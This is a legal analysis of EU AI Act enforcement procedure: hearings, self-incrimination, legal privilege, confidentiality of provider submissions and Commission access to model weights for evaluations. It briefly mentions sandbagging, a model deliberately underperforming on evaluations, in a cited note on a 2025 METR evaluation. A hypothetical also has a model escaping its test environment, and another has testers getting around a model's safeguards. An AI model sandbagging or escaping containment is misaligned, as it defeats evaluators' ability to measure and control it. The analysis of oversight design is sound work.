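The Implementing Regulation provides only for written observations. In competition cases, a company can demand an oral hearing, which an independent hearing officer chairs. The hearing officer also settles disputes over deadlines, confidentiality and access to the file, and reports on whether the Commission respected the company's rights. Officials in the investigating department have no say in these decisions.

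CCIA Europe asked for neither of these safeguards, and the EU's newer digital laws don't include them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) sets the procedural rules for the Digital Services Act, and its chapter on the right to be heard covers only written observations and access to the file. EU law does not generally require an oral hearing, and in competition cases the commissioners who adopt the fine do not usually attend it. Still, disputes about AI models can depend on points that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. If the two sides disagree about whether a test result was a fluke, a meeting with the engineers might help more than further written observations, and the Commission is free to invite them.

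The lack of a hearing officer is more serious. When a provider asks for more time or a rival objects to the release of its memo, the decision falls to the Commission, which is also building the case. The Commission argues that a court can later review everything. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Menarini* (2011) that an administrative authority may impose severe fines if a court with full jurisdiction can review them. This makes the system lawful, but a ruling three years later does little to help a provider that has one week to respond. The Commission could assign these disputes to an official outside the AI Office without waiting for a change in the law.

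### Can a provider stay silent?

Neither the AI Act's rules on model providers nor the Implementing Regulation mentions self-incrimination, but the Court of Justice set the basic rule in *Orkem* (1989). The Commission may compel a company to answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they prove a breach, but not to admit the breach. *Orkem* was a competition case, but the Court based the rule on the rights of defence, so it very probably applies to the AI Act as well.

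The Commission can therefore demand a list of the safety tests a provider ran, with dates and results, but not an answer to "Why did you break Article 55?" A question about why the provider considered its tests sufficient is harder to classify. The answer could amount to an admission, but a provider of a model with systemic risk is supposed to have made that assessment before release. The provider would have a weak case for withholding an explanation it had already written down, and a stronger one for refusing to write one afterwards.

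Individuals have more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court held that a person facing punitive administrative penalties may refuse to give answers that could establish their own liability. Fines under Article 101 fall on providers, which are nearly always companies, so an engineer's right to silence would rarely protect the employer.

### Are the lawyers' memos safe?

EU law also lets companies withhold some legal advice from the Commission, under a rule known as legal professional privilege. Under *AM & S* (1982), the advice must come from an independent lawyer entitled to practise in Europe and must relate to the company's rights of defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court refused to protect advice from in-house lawyers, because they depend on their employer.

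These limits matter a great deal to AI companies in California. A memo from a company's own lawyers on whether an incident had to be reported might be privileged in an American court, but the Commission could demand it. The same would be true of advice from an outside firm in San Francisco whose lawyers cannot practise in the EU. A cautious provider will send sensitive questions to outside lawyers who can. This protects the provider, but its own lawyers may then write down fewer doubts about safety.

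The AI Act does not expressly apply these rules to model providers. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), a case about tax reporting, the Court based the secrecy of legal advice on the Charter's right to private life, so some protection very likely exists outside competition law. It is less certain whether the exclusion of in-house lawyers would also apply there.

### Going to court

A provider cannot challenge preliminary findings in court, because they do not bind it. The Court of Justice decided this for competition cases in *IBM* (1981). The provider can challenge binding decisions, such as a fine, an interim measure or an order to give access to its model. It has two months to do so, plus ten days for distance under the court's rules.

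Bringing a case does not suspend the decision. This matters less for a fine, because the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee until the judgment. To suspend other decisions, the provider must ask the President of the General Court for interim relief. It has to show that its case has some merit and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Lost income rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The judge also weighs the provider's interests against the public's.

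Facebook had some success with this in 2020, when the Commission demanded many internal documents in a competition investigation. Facebook objected that the search terms would also catch employees' private information, such as medical details. The President suspended the demand for those documents until the Commission agreed to examine them in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present. A provider could ask for a similar, milder arrangement if the Commission wanted to copy its source code.

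In 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. Amazon had argued that publication would expose confidential information. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in March 2024, accepting that the harm to Amazon could be serious and irreparable but giving more weight to the law's public aims. A provider that wanted to keep a model on the market despite evidence of a danger to life would be even less likely to succeed.

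The Commission can also lose an entire case because of procedural mistakes. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies. Qualcomm could not check whether those conversations contained anything that would have helped it. The AI Office relies heavily on informal talks, and the Implementing Regulation does not require it to keep minutes. The Office would be wise to keep them anyway, especially when it talks to a provider's rivals and customers.

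### The rules for AI systems

For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the European Parliament and Council put the main safeguards into the Act itself. Article 75d(1) applies the same Article 18 rights as Article 94. Article 75d(2) guarantees the rights of defence and gives companies access to the file through "negotiated disclosure", in which the company and the AI Office try to agree on the terms. If they cannot agree, the AI Office decides. As with models, companies cannot see internal documents or correspondence between authorities.

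The AI Office must send these companies preliminary findings before it formally finds any breach, whether or not it plans a fine, and must explain which measures it is considering. A company will therefore see the case against it before it has to redesign its chatbot, for example. Model providers have no such express guarantee, even when they have to withdraw the underlying model.

Article 75d(3) allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules on access to the file. Rijo reports that the Commission published a ten-page draft on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. Under the draft, only a company's outside advisers would see the file. If this restriction covered the documents cited in the preliminary findings, it would be stricter than the rules for models, and a company would find it hard to answer evidence that none of its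 own staff had seen.

The Future of Life Institute broadly supported the safeguards for file access in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November. It asked for more protection for third parties who supply information, and for equal treatment on time limits.

There was no sign by 5 December 2026 that the Commission had adopted the draft. The planned date looks optimistic. The rules for models were due in the second quarter of 2026, but the Commission adopted them on 20 July, 102 days after the consultation closed. At the same pace, the Commission would adopt the rules for AI systems in mid-February 2027. Until then, the AI Office can negotiate access case by case, because the rights in Article 75d do not depend on the detailed rules.

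## How is the information a provider submits kept confidential?

Suppose an AI provider finishes an internal risk assessment of its newest model in January 2027. It describes how well the model broke into simulated hospital networks, how testers got around its safeguards, and why managers decided to release it anyway. The AI Office demands a copy under Article 91. The provider must hand over the assessment, including the trade secrets in it, and then depend on the Commission to keep the contents secret.

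Article 78 of the AI Act contains the main confidentiality rules, which cover everything authorities obtain while applying the Act. The EU treaties add a duty of secrecy for the officials who read what a provider submits. In cases that may end in a fine, Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation adds a procedure for deciding which passages are confidential.

The provider must send the assessment digitally, with an electronic signature that identifies the signatory and reveals later changes. The European Commission accepts registered post or hand delivery only when exceptional circumstances make digital transmission impossible or exceedingly difficult, so a provider cannot choose paper just because it considers paper safer. The Implementing Regulation does not mention encryption, although the Commission may issue technical specifications for sending documents.

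### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, in the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. It lists five interests that they must protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
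- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Several of these interests can apply to one document. The provider's method for testing its model on hospital networks may be a trade secret. A description of how to get around the safeguards is dangerous even if it has no commercial value, so public security is the better reason to protect it. The second interest can work against the provider, because it allows the AI Office to withhold which of the provider's tests it plans to repeat.

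The protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. This exception matters mostly to reporters and whistleblowers. A court would be unlikely to read it as general permission for the AI Office to publish what it receives.

Paragraph 2 allows authorities to request only "strictly necessary" data. The AI Office could easily justify asking for the whole risk assessment, but not for the salaries of the people who wrote it. Authorities must also take adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

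Paragraph 3 concerns information that authorities exchange in confidence. Before disclosing it, they must consult "the originating national competent authority" and, in some police and border cases, also the body using the AI system. The wording does not make clear whether the duty to consult applies outside such cases. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a document that the AI Office has passed to a national authority, because the Commission is not a national authority. The provider has no right to be consulted.

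Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as duties to provide information under national criminal law. If the assessment shows that the model can break into hospital networks, Article 78 does not stop the Commission from warning the member states. Proportionality would still require the Commission to leave out the method if the warning works without it.

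Under paragraph 5, the Commission and member states may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but they must first have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The paragraph covers only "regulatory authorities", so it may exclude bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them. The paragraph does not require the Commission to tell the provider about an exchange, so a Californian company might not know that a document it gave the Commission had reached a regulator in its own country.

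### Model documentation

Article 53(7), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to any information or documentation obtained under Article 53, "including trade secrets". Article 55(3), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, uses the identical sentence to cover what providers of models with systemic risk submit, such as incident reports. Officials must therefore keep routine paperwork at least as confidential as evidence from an investigation.

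Article 53(7) may also protect the documentation that a provider gives its business customers, since they too obtain it under Article 53. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read it as limiting what the provider has to share with these customers. A confidentiality clause in the contract is still safer.

### The people who read it

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits officials and committee members from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy. *Article 339* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives companies' business relations and costs as examples. The duty continues after they leave their jobs, so an engineer who moves from the AI Office to a provider's rival must not tell the new employer what that provider's risk assessment contained.

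Stopping the engineer from using that knowledge is much harder. Someone who has read five companies' risk assessments knows which tests are a waste of time, and can steer a new employer away from them without revealing a document. EU staff rules partly address this. Officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it conflicts with the institution's interests.

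In *Bank Austria* (2006), the General Court held that professional secrecy covers information only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. If a manager wrote in the risk assessment that the company should release the model before the regulator noticed the problem, publishing the remark would certainly harm the company, but a court would be unlikely to find that the company's interest in hiding it deserves protection.

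Commercial secrets also lose their protection with age. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who lost money through a fraudulent company asked the German financial supervisor for documents about it. According to Agence Europe's *Content of supervision file is not necessarily confidential, says Court*, the Court of Justice held that a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential and that information in it generally loses its confidentiality once it is at least five years old. An older secret can stay protected if the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position.

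Five years of protection is generous for a training method, but instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could remain dangerous for longer, especially if newer models share the weakness. The five-year presumption applies to information kept confidential for its commercial importance, so the Commission could continue to protect the instructions for security reasons.

The Commission may also show the assessment to independent experts it has appointed to evaluate the model. CCIA Europe complained that the draft Implementing Regulation ignored the cybersecurity duty in Article 78(2) and did not require experts to delete the information they received. The final text applies Article 78(2) and Article 339 to the experts. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to keep information safe.

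The trade association also objected that one expert could evaluate several competing providers. The Commission must now consider earlier appointments when it judges an expert's independence, but it did not ban the practice. A ban would reduce the risk of one company's secrets reaching another, but there are so few qualified evaluators that it might leave some models without an evaluator.

### Marking the secrets

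Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against a rival that never tested its own model on hospital networks. The Commission wants to use the provider's risk assessment as evidence of what a careful company does, and the provider agrees to supply a copy for that case.

Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation now applies. The Commission must tell the provider that the accused company may get access to the document. Normally, the company's staff get redacted copies and its outside advisers get full ones, as the previous section explained.

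The Commission may ask the provider to mark the passages it considers confidential. It may also set a deadline for the provider to give reasons for each document or passage, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe what it has removed. For the risk assessment, the result might look like this:

| Passage | Reason for secrecy | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke into 14 of 30 simulated hospital networks | The exact result would help competitors judge their own models | "The model broke into between 10 and 20 networks" |
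| Instructions for getting around the safeguards | Criminals could use them | "[Method for getting around safeguards, two paragraphs]" |
| The name of the outside testing company | The contract is confidential | "An outside testing company" |
| Scores the provider has already published | None | No redaction |

If the provider does not respond, the Commission "may consider" that the document contains no confidential information. The provider does not lose protection automatically, and Article 78 still applies. The Commission could hardly justify releasing instructions for a cyberattack on hospitals because the provider missed a deadline. Ordinary commercial information is more at risk, because officials may not realise that a harmless-looking number reveals how a company trains its models.

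The Commission can also reject a claim that the provider made on time, either because it concludes that the passage is not confidential or because it finds that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must then tell the provider, which has one week to object. If the provider objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision before it can disclose the passage, and the provider can challenge that decision in court. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), for example, a chemicals company went to the Court of Justice of the EU to challenge the Commission's refusal to keep parts of a cartel decision confidential.

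### Helping voluntarily

Under Article 9(2), people who supply documents voluntarily "agree" that the accused company may get access to them. They do not agree to publication, and they can still ask for redactions. However, the provider in the example has accepted that the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts may read its entire risk assessment.

A company that supplies documents under compulsion faces the same rules on access, so agreeing to access makes only a modest practical difference, mainly to how easily the company can object later. The Commission may withhold a document even from outside advisers in exceptional circumstances, but a company that has agreed to access will find it harder to argue that disclosing the document to them would cause it intolerable harm.

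A cautious company might therefore wait for a compulsory request instead of volunteering. But Article 91 allows the Commission to demand information from a provider only to assess that provider's own compliance, so the Commission cannot use it to compel a rival, a business customer or a testing company to give evidence against someone else. Providers have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), but customers and testing companies do not. Outside witnesses will therefore nearly always count as volunteers, and some will decide it is safer to say nothing.

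The Commission could reduce this problem without changing the rules. Before accepting a document, it could explain who may read it and ask for a version without the most sensitive details. The provider's assessment would be almost as useful in the rival's case if it showed only that the provider had run the hospital test, when it did so, and how much the test cost.

### What about earlier conversations?

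Article 9(1) protects only information that the Commission has obtained for proceedings it has already opened with a view to a fine. It does not cover what a provider says in a technical compliance dialogue or a structured dialogue before proceedings open, or its answers to requests for information sent before then. Article 78 and professional secrecy are probably the only protection for most of what providers have told the AI Office so far.

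Article 78 prohibits the same leaks, but it has no procedure for marking secrets and does not guarantee a week's notice before disclosure. The general principles of EU law probably fill part of this gap. In *AKZO Chemie* (see the previous section), the Court of Justice required the Commission to hear a company and give it time to go to court before revealing its business secrets. A provider would have a good argument that the same protection applies to documents from informal talks.

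Such a document may later end up in the Commission's file for a fine. The Commission can then ask the provider to mark the secrets in it, because that part of Article 9 covers all "documents in its file". But the duty to warn the provider that others may get access covers only documents obtained for the opened proceedings, so the provider might not find out in time.

Conversations are harder to protect than documents because there may be nothing to mark as confidential. If an engineer mentions on a call that the model once escaped from its test environment, the only record may be an official's notes. A provider would be wise to send a short written summary after each meeting and mark the confidential parts. This makes the dialogue somewhat more formal, though, when it is supposed to encourage people to speak freely.

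### Can other authorities use the document?

A provider may worry less about a leak than about the lawful use of its risk assessment in a different case. The document might show, for example, that the provider agreed with a competitor to delay a release, or that it trained its model on private messages.

EU laws often state what authorities may do with the information they collect. The amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 restrict the use of information about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises to "the purpose of this Regulation". The EU's merger rules, as published by Better Regulation, are stricter and allow use only for the relevant request, investigation or hearing. Better Regulation's text of the Digital Markets Act names the other laws for which the Commission may use certain information, such as merger rules and the GDPR.

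Neither Article 78 nor Article 91 contains such a clause, but the more convincing reading is that the use of information about models is still restricted to the purpose for which it was obtained. One could argue against this that lawmakers knew how to write such a restriction and chose not to do so for models. However, Article 91 requires the European Commission to state the purpose of each request, and this requirement would achieve little if the Commission could then use the answer for any purpose. Article 78 also links deletion to the purpose for which an authority obtained the data. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those it had stated.

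A ban on disclosure does not guarantee that officials will disregard the information in their work, according to a Court of Justice summary published by Lexploria. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission as evidence in their own competition cases. It also held that they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open an investigation and collect the evidence themselves.

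Competition officials at the Commission therefore probably could not use the AI Office's copy of the assessment to prove an illegal agreement. But if they learned of the agreement, they could open a case and demand the same document under competition law. This is a real risk for the provider because both departments belong to the Commission. For AI systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* requires national market surveillance authorities to report each year any information that may interest competition enforcers. The Act's rules on supervising model providers contain no similar duty.

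Data protection authorities are in much the same position. The July 2026 amendments allow national bodies that enforce fundamental rights to obtain documents from market surveillance authorities, and both kinds of authority may exchange information to enforce other EU laws. These rules concern national supervision of AI systems and do not clearly give access to the Commission's files on models. A data protection authority that suspected a provider of using private messages illegally would normally have to question the provider under the GDPR.

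Copyright is different because authors mostly enforce it themselves in national courts. An author has no right to read the Commission's file, and an accused provider's advisers may not use what they see there in a copyright case. A national judge, however, could ask the Commission for documents. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fish fraud wanted EU inspection reports, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission must help unless it has overriding reasons to refuse. According to a judgment summarised by BAILII, national courts are presumed to protect business secrets in such documents. In most copyright cases, it would be simpler for the judge to order the provider to produce the documents.

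Sharing a document with a member state can also cause problems if that state has a commercial interest in the market. In *SEP* (1994), a Dutch electricity company objected to the Commission sending its gas contract with a Norwegian supplier to the Dutch authorities, because the Dutch state part-owned a competing gas company. The Court held that the Commission must hear a company that objects in this way and allow it to go to court before sending the document. A provider could make the same argument if the AI Office wanted to share its risk assessment with a government that owned part of a rival AI company.

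### What if the document leaks?

The AI Act gives a provider no special right to compensation if the Commission leaks its information. But the provider can sue the EU for damages before the General Court under Article 340 of the Treaty, normally within five years. It must prove that the Commission seriously breached a rule meant to protect it and that the breach caused it actual damage.

A company that wins such a case may receive little compensation. In *Idromacchine* (2011), an Italian manufacturer claimed millions after the Commission published a decision accusing it of supplying defective tanks. The General Court found a breach of professional secrecy and awarded €20,000 for the harm to the company's reputation. A provider whose risk assessment leaked would struggle to show how many sales it lost because a competitor had read the document. If national authorities, experts and lawyers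 also had copies, the provider might not be able to prove who leaked it.

The provider can also take action against whoever receives the secret. Under the trade secrets directive, a national court can forbid a competitor to use information if the competitor knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained or disclosed it unlawfully. But this does not help much once the document is freely available online.

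In the best-known case of the Commission failing to protect an informant, Stanley Adams reported the illegal practices of his employer, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, in 1973. The Commission gave the company documents that helped it identify Adams, and did not warn him when it learned that the company was considering criminal charges. Swiss police arrested him when he returned to Switzerland, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for only half of the damage, because Adams had also been careless. People who tell the AI Office about dangerous models may take similar risks.

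A more recent breach involved documents that companies had submitted to a regulator. In December 2020, hackers gained access to files on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU. Some of the files appeared online the following month. The agency said the hackers had altered some of them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. An AI provider's risk assessment could likewise be stolen and altered to make its model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

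The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU institutions were not as well prepared for cyberattacks as the threat required. A regulation adopted in 2023 now requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. CCIA Europe still wanted specific security rules for AI Act documents, modelled on the GDPR, and the breach at the medicines agency suggests the request was reasonable. A successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, so damages are a weak substitute for good protection. The surest protection is for the AI Office to read sensitive passages on the provider's premises, when it can, instead of taking a copy.

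### Do companies claim too much secrecy?

A company can mark an entire document as secret in a few minutes, and officials may then spend days working out which passages deserve protection. In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2025), Gauci warns that such claims could obstruct enforcement of the AI Act. Gauci argues that regulators must meet a high standard to obtain information, while companies can invoke trade secrets with little evidence.

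Part of this argument relies on wording that is not in the Act. Gauci quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement" and as including the words "in accordance with Union and national law on confidentiality". The article contains neither phrase. Instead of the second, it has only "in accordance with Union or national law", which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* also reproduces. Gauci also presents "strictly necessary" as the standard for disclosure, but the phrase limits what authorities may request.

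Model providers risk a fine if they do not answer a request under Article 91, so Gauci's conclusion that regulators must first litigate to see secret material is wrong for these providers. Article 53 distinguishes between public disclosure and confidential disclosure to regulators, since only the training summary is public, so Gauci is also wrong to say that the Act fails to make this distinction.

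The concern about exaggerated confidentiality claims is still justified, because such claims can delay a case and hide information from an accused company's staff and from the public. Gauci proposed giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would get the material in a secure environment. Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation, which the Commission adopted a year later, addresses part of the problem by letting officials demand reasons and ignore claims that a company does not support. But it sets no deadline, and no provision clearly allows a fine for claiming too much.

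Gauci, and Margoni and King, also rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency cited trade secrets when she asked how it had assessed her. The Court of Justice held that the data protection authority or a court, not the agency, had to weigh the competing interests, so the agency had to give one of them the disputed information. Margoni and King want the same approach under the AI Act. Companies would have to prove that they need secrecy, and authorities would have to record reasons that a court could review.

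The case concerned a person's right to information under the GDPR, so it does not give authors or researchers a new right to see AI companies' documents. But its division of work makes sense for the AI Act too, because a company is a poor judge of its own claim to secrecy. Under the EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, a company that withholds data to protect trade secrets must already justify the decision in writing and notify the national authority, according to Freshfields.

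The AI Office could ask for similar reasons whenever a provider submits a document, not only in cases that may end in a fine. Requiring one sentence per redaction would discourage careless claims and take little time for a company that knows which information is secret. The explanations would also help officials protect the right passages years later, after the people who wrote the document have left.

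### When does the Commission delete it?

The Commission must delete the provider's risk assessment once it no longer needs the document for the purpose for which it was obtained, but Article 78 sets no date. If the Commission fines the rival in 2029 and the courts uphold the fine in 2033, the Commission will need the document at least until then. Deleting it earlier could destroy evidence that the rival needs for its defence. Independent experts should be able to delete their copies much sooner, when they have finished their evaluation.

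Even after the last court judgment, other EU rules may delay deletion. The EU institutions must preserve documents of historical value and normally open their archives after 30 years, with exceptions for commercial interests. Article 78 allows for this by requiring deletion "in accordance with applicable Union or national law".

No rule requires the Commission to tell the provider that it has deleted the document, so the provider may have to ask. The provider will also want to know about copies held by national authorities, in experts' files and in backups.

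## What happens when the regulator needs access to the model itself?

A company can black out the trade secrets in a document before handing it over, but it cannot do the same with a model's weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make the model work. A single weight reveals almost nothing, but someone who has all of them has the product. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

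Redaction therefore doesn't help when the Commission tests a model. The Commission has to limit what its evaluators can do with the model and decide where the weights stay during testing.

### What can the Commission ask for?

Once it has grounds for an evaluation, the European Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", under Article 92(3) of the AI Act. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation adds internal access, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the running system's state. The Commission may request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording does not limit requests to those levels.

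The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the conditions. It may also set minimum speeds, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These requirements matter because an evaluator may need thousands of answers to measure a rare behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can make statistically significant results impossible.

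The draft of March 2026 drew many objections. PPC Land reported that the business association AI & Partners complained that employee-level access is an inconsistent standard because it differs from one provider to the next. The association wanted access to be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". "Appropriate" is weaker, but a court would apply the necessity test anyway as part of proportionality.

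The Commission may also have a provider send it live data through an API. CCIA Europe objected that providers had no say in how this would work. Under the final rules, the Commission may invite a provider to suggest other methods, but it does not have to.

### From least to most intrusive

Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out, from grey-box and white-box access, which reveal some or all of its internal workings. The table combines these levels with the forms of access in the Implementing Regulation:

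| Form of access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| **The model as customers use it** | Does the released product refuse dangerous requests? |
| **The model without its safeguards, with its written reasoning visible** | What could it do if the safeguards failed? |
| **Probabilities of possible answers, and further training on chosen examples** | How likely is a rare dangerous answer? Can training bring out an ability that questions did not reveal? |
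| **Internal calculations, which evaluators can read and change** | Does the model have abilities or tendencies that its answers do not show? |
| **Source code** | Does the software around the model work as the documentation claims? |
| **Hosting infrastructure** | Is the model well protected against theft? Do customers get the version that the provider tested? |
| **A copy of the weights** | Do the results hold on computers that the provider does not control? |

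The order of the middle rows is debatable, because officials who read one file of source code on a provider's screen probably learn less than an evaluator who spends a month examining the model's internal calculations.

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a model could help amateurs make a toxin. The evaluators ask the public version how to make it, and the model refuses. This shows that the safeguards stopped these particular questions, but not what the model could do without them, so the evaluators request a version without safeguards. If that version gives competent help, they know the model has the ability and have no reason to look inside it. If it fails, they may need to train it further or examine its internal calculations to find out whether it lacks the ability or merely did not show it.

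If the Commission is concerned about theft, officials need to see the servers, and talking to the model would not help. For most questions about a provider's copyright policy, they do not need access to the model at all. Proportionate access is therefore the least intrusive form that can answer the question, which may not be the first one in the table.

The case for deeper access is strong where the risk is grave. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately underperforms. The institute also wanted the rules to guarantee access to versions with and without safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but employee-level access would include them if the provider's staff can use them.

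Short access periods also limit what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum or maximum duration, so the Commission can give its own evaluators more time, but this would also occupy the provider's staff and expose its secrets for longer.

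### Does the Commission need the weights?

BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to drop access to weights altogether. It argued that regulators expect developers to guard their weights and would contradict themselves by demanding access to them. It also warned that other governments, including hostile ones, might then make the same demand. BSA pointed out that the Code of Practice lets providers offer outside evaluators API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead of the weights.

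These are good arguments against giving the Commission a copy. But the Implementing Regulation mentions "access to model weights", which does not have to mean a copy. Evaluators can run a program on the weights in the provider's data centre and take away only the results. They could answer nearly every question this way that they could answer with a copy, so the Commission would find it very hard to show that it needed one. It would need strong reasons to distrust the provider's computers, and a secure place to store the weights.

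BSA's other requests were less convincing. It saw no added value in source code, although Article 92 expressly mentions it. It also wanted evaluators to inspect the system's state but not modify it, because it feared they might alter a live model. That ban would rule out tests that change an internal calculation to see how the answer changes. The final text allows modification "during interaction with the model". The Commission can address BSA's concern by testing a separate running copy that no customer uses.

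The association was right about hosting. Many providers rent servers from a cloud company, and a model with public weights may run on thousands of computers its developer does not know about. The final text does not distinguish these cases. A provider can hardly have a duty to open buildings it does not control, so a sensible reading is that the duty covers only infrastructure the provider owns or can lawfully give access to. If a model's weights are public, the Commission can download them.

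### Should the provider record the tests?

AI companies normally log who connects to their models, when, and what those users do. Under Article 2(3), the European Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process". The draft would have let the Commission demand that the provider "disable and remove" the logging.

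The Future of Life Institute supported the rule because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. This can happen unintentionally if recorded questions end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. A leaked test is much less useful because the model may have learned the answers. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons, are also too sensitive to leave in a company's records.

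But providers also use these logs to detect theft. BSA objected that without them a provider could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that disabling the logs conflicts with the duty in Article 55 to protect models with systemic risk, and possibly with rules that data protection, cybersecurity and financial authorities enforce.

The conflict with Article 55 is probably smaller than CCIA Europe suggests, since the Commission could hardly punish a provider for obeying its own order. BSA's claim that the rule has no basis in Article 92 is also doubtful, because that article requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations. But the security risk is real, because if the weights leaked during an evaluation without logs, the provider might never find out how and could not prove a claim for damages.

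The two sides could resolve much of the dispute by separating the content of the tests from the security records. The provider does not need to read the evaluators' questions to see that an account has connected or that an unusual amount of data is leaving its systems. The Commission could have the provider stop recording the questions and answers but continue recording everything else. If even connection times would reveal too much, the Commission or a neutral third party could hold the records and release them only after a suspected breach. BSA proposed something similar, a logging protocol that both sides agree on in advance.

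The words "to the extent necessary" support this solution. They also suggest that the Commission should disable less logging as its access gets deeper. An evaluator who receives only text through an API has little opportunity to steal the weights, but one who works on the servers that store them might be able to, so a complete ban on logging would be hardest to justify in that case.

### Who does the testing?

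If the Commission appoints independent experts instead of using its own staff, it may choose them through a public call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through a public procurement procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel, although CCIA Europe objected that the Act does not give the panel this task. The association's concern about impartiality is more reasonable, because a panel member who voted to issue an alert about a model is not the ideal person to test whether the alert was justified.

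To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Future of Life Institute called the draft criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the previous five years.

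A stricter rule would shut out many of the few people qualified to do the work. The institute itself proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028, while the profession grows, provided that experts had no current ties to any provider. It also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment. The final rules require a declaration of interest, as the institute had asked, but contain no waiting period. This is a gap because an expert who hopes to work for a provider has a reason to judge its model leniently.

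Experts are also bound by the secrecy and security duties described in the previous section. If a provider believes that an expert lacks the required independence, expertise or objectivity, for example because the expert once sued it or advises a rival, it can submit reasoned observations. The draft did not include this right. The right is still weak, because the Commission may dismiss an expert on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the point, and even then it does not have to. The evaluation also continues in the meantime, so a provider with a serious objection should raise it before giving the expert access.

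Evaluators hired by providers may face separate requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to a workshop on these evaluators' independence and qualifications. The workshop's scope excluded the Commission's own experts.

### Testing without taking the model away

The simplest safeguard is to keep the weights on the provider's servers. Evaluators can work on the provider's premises or use an API that lets them examine the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

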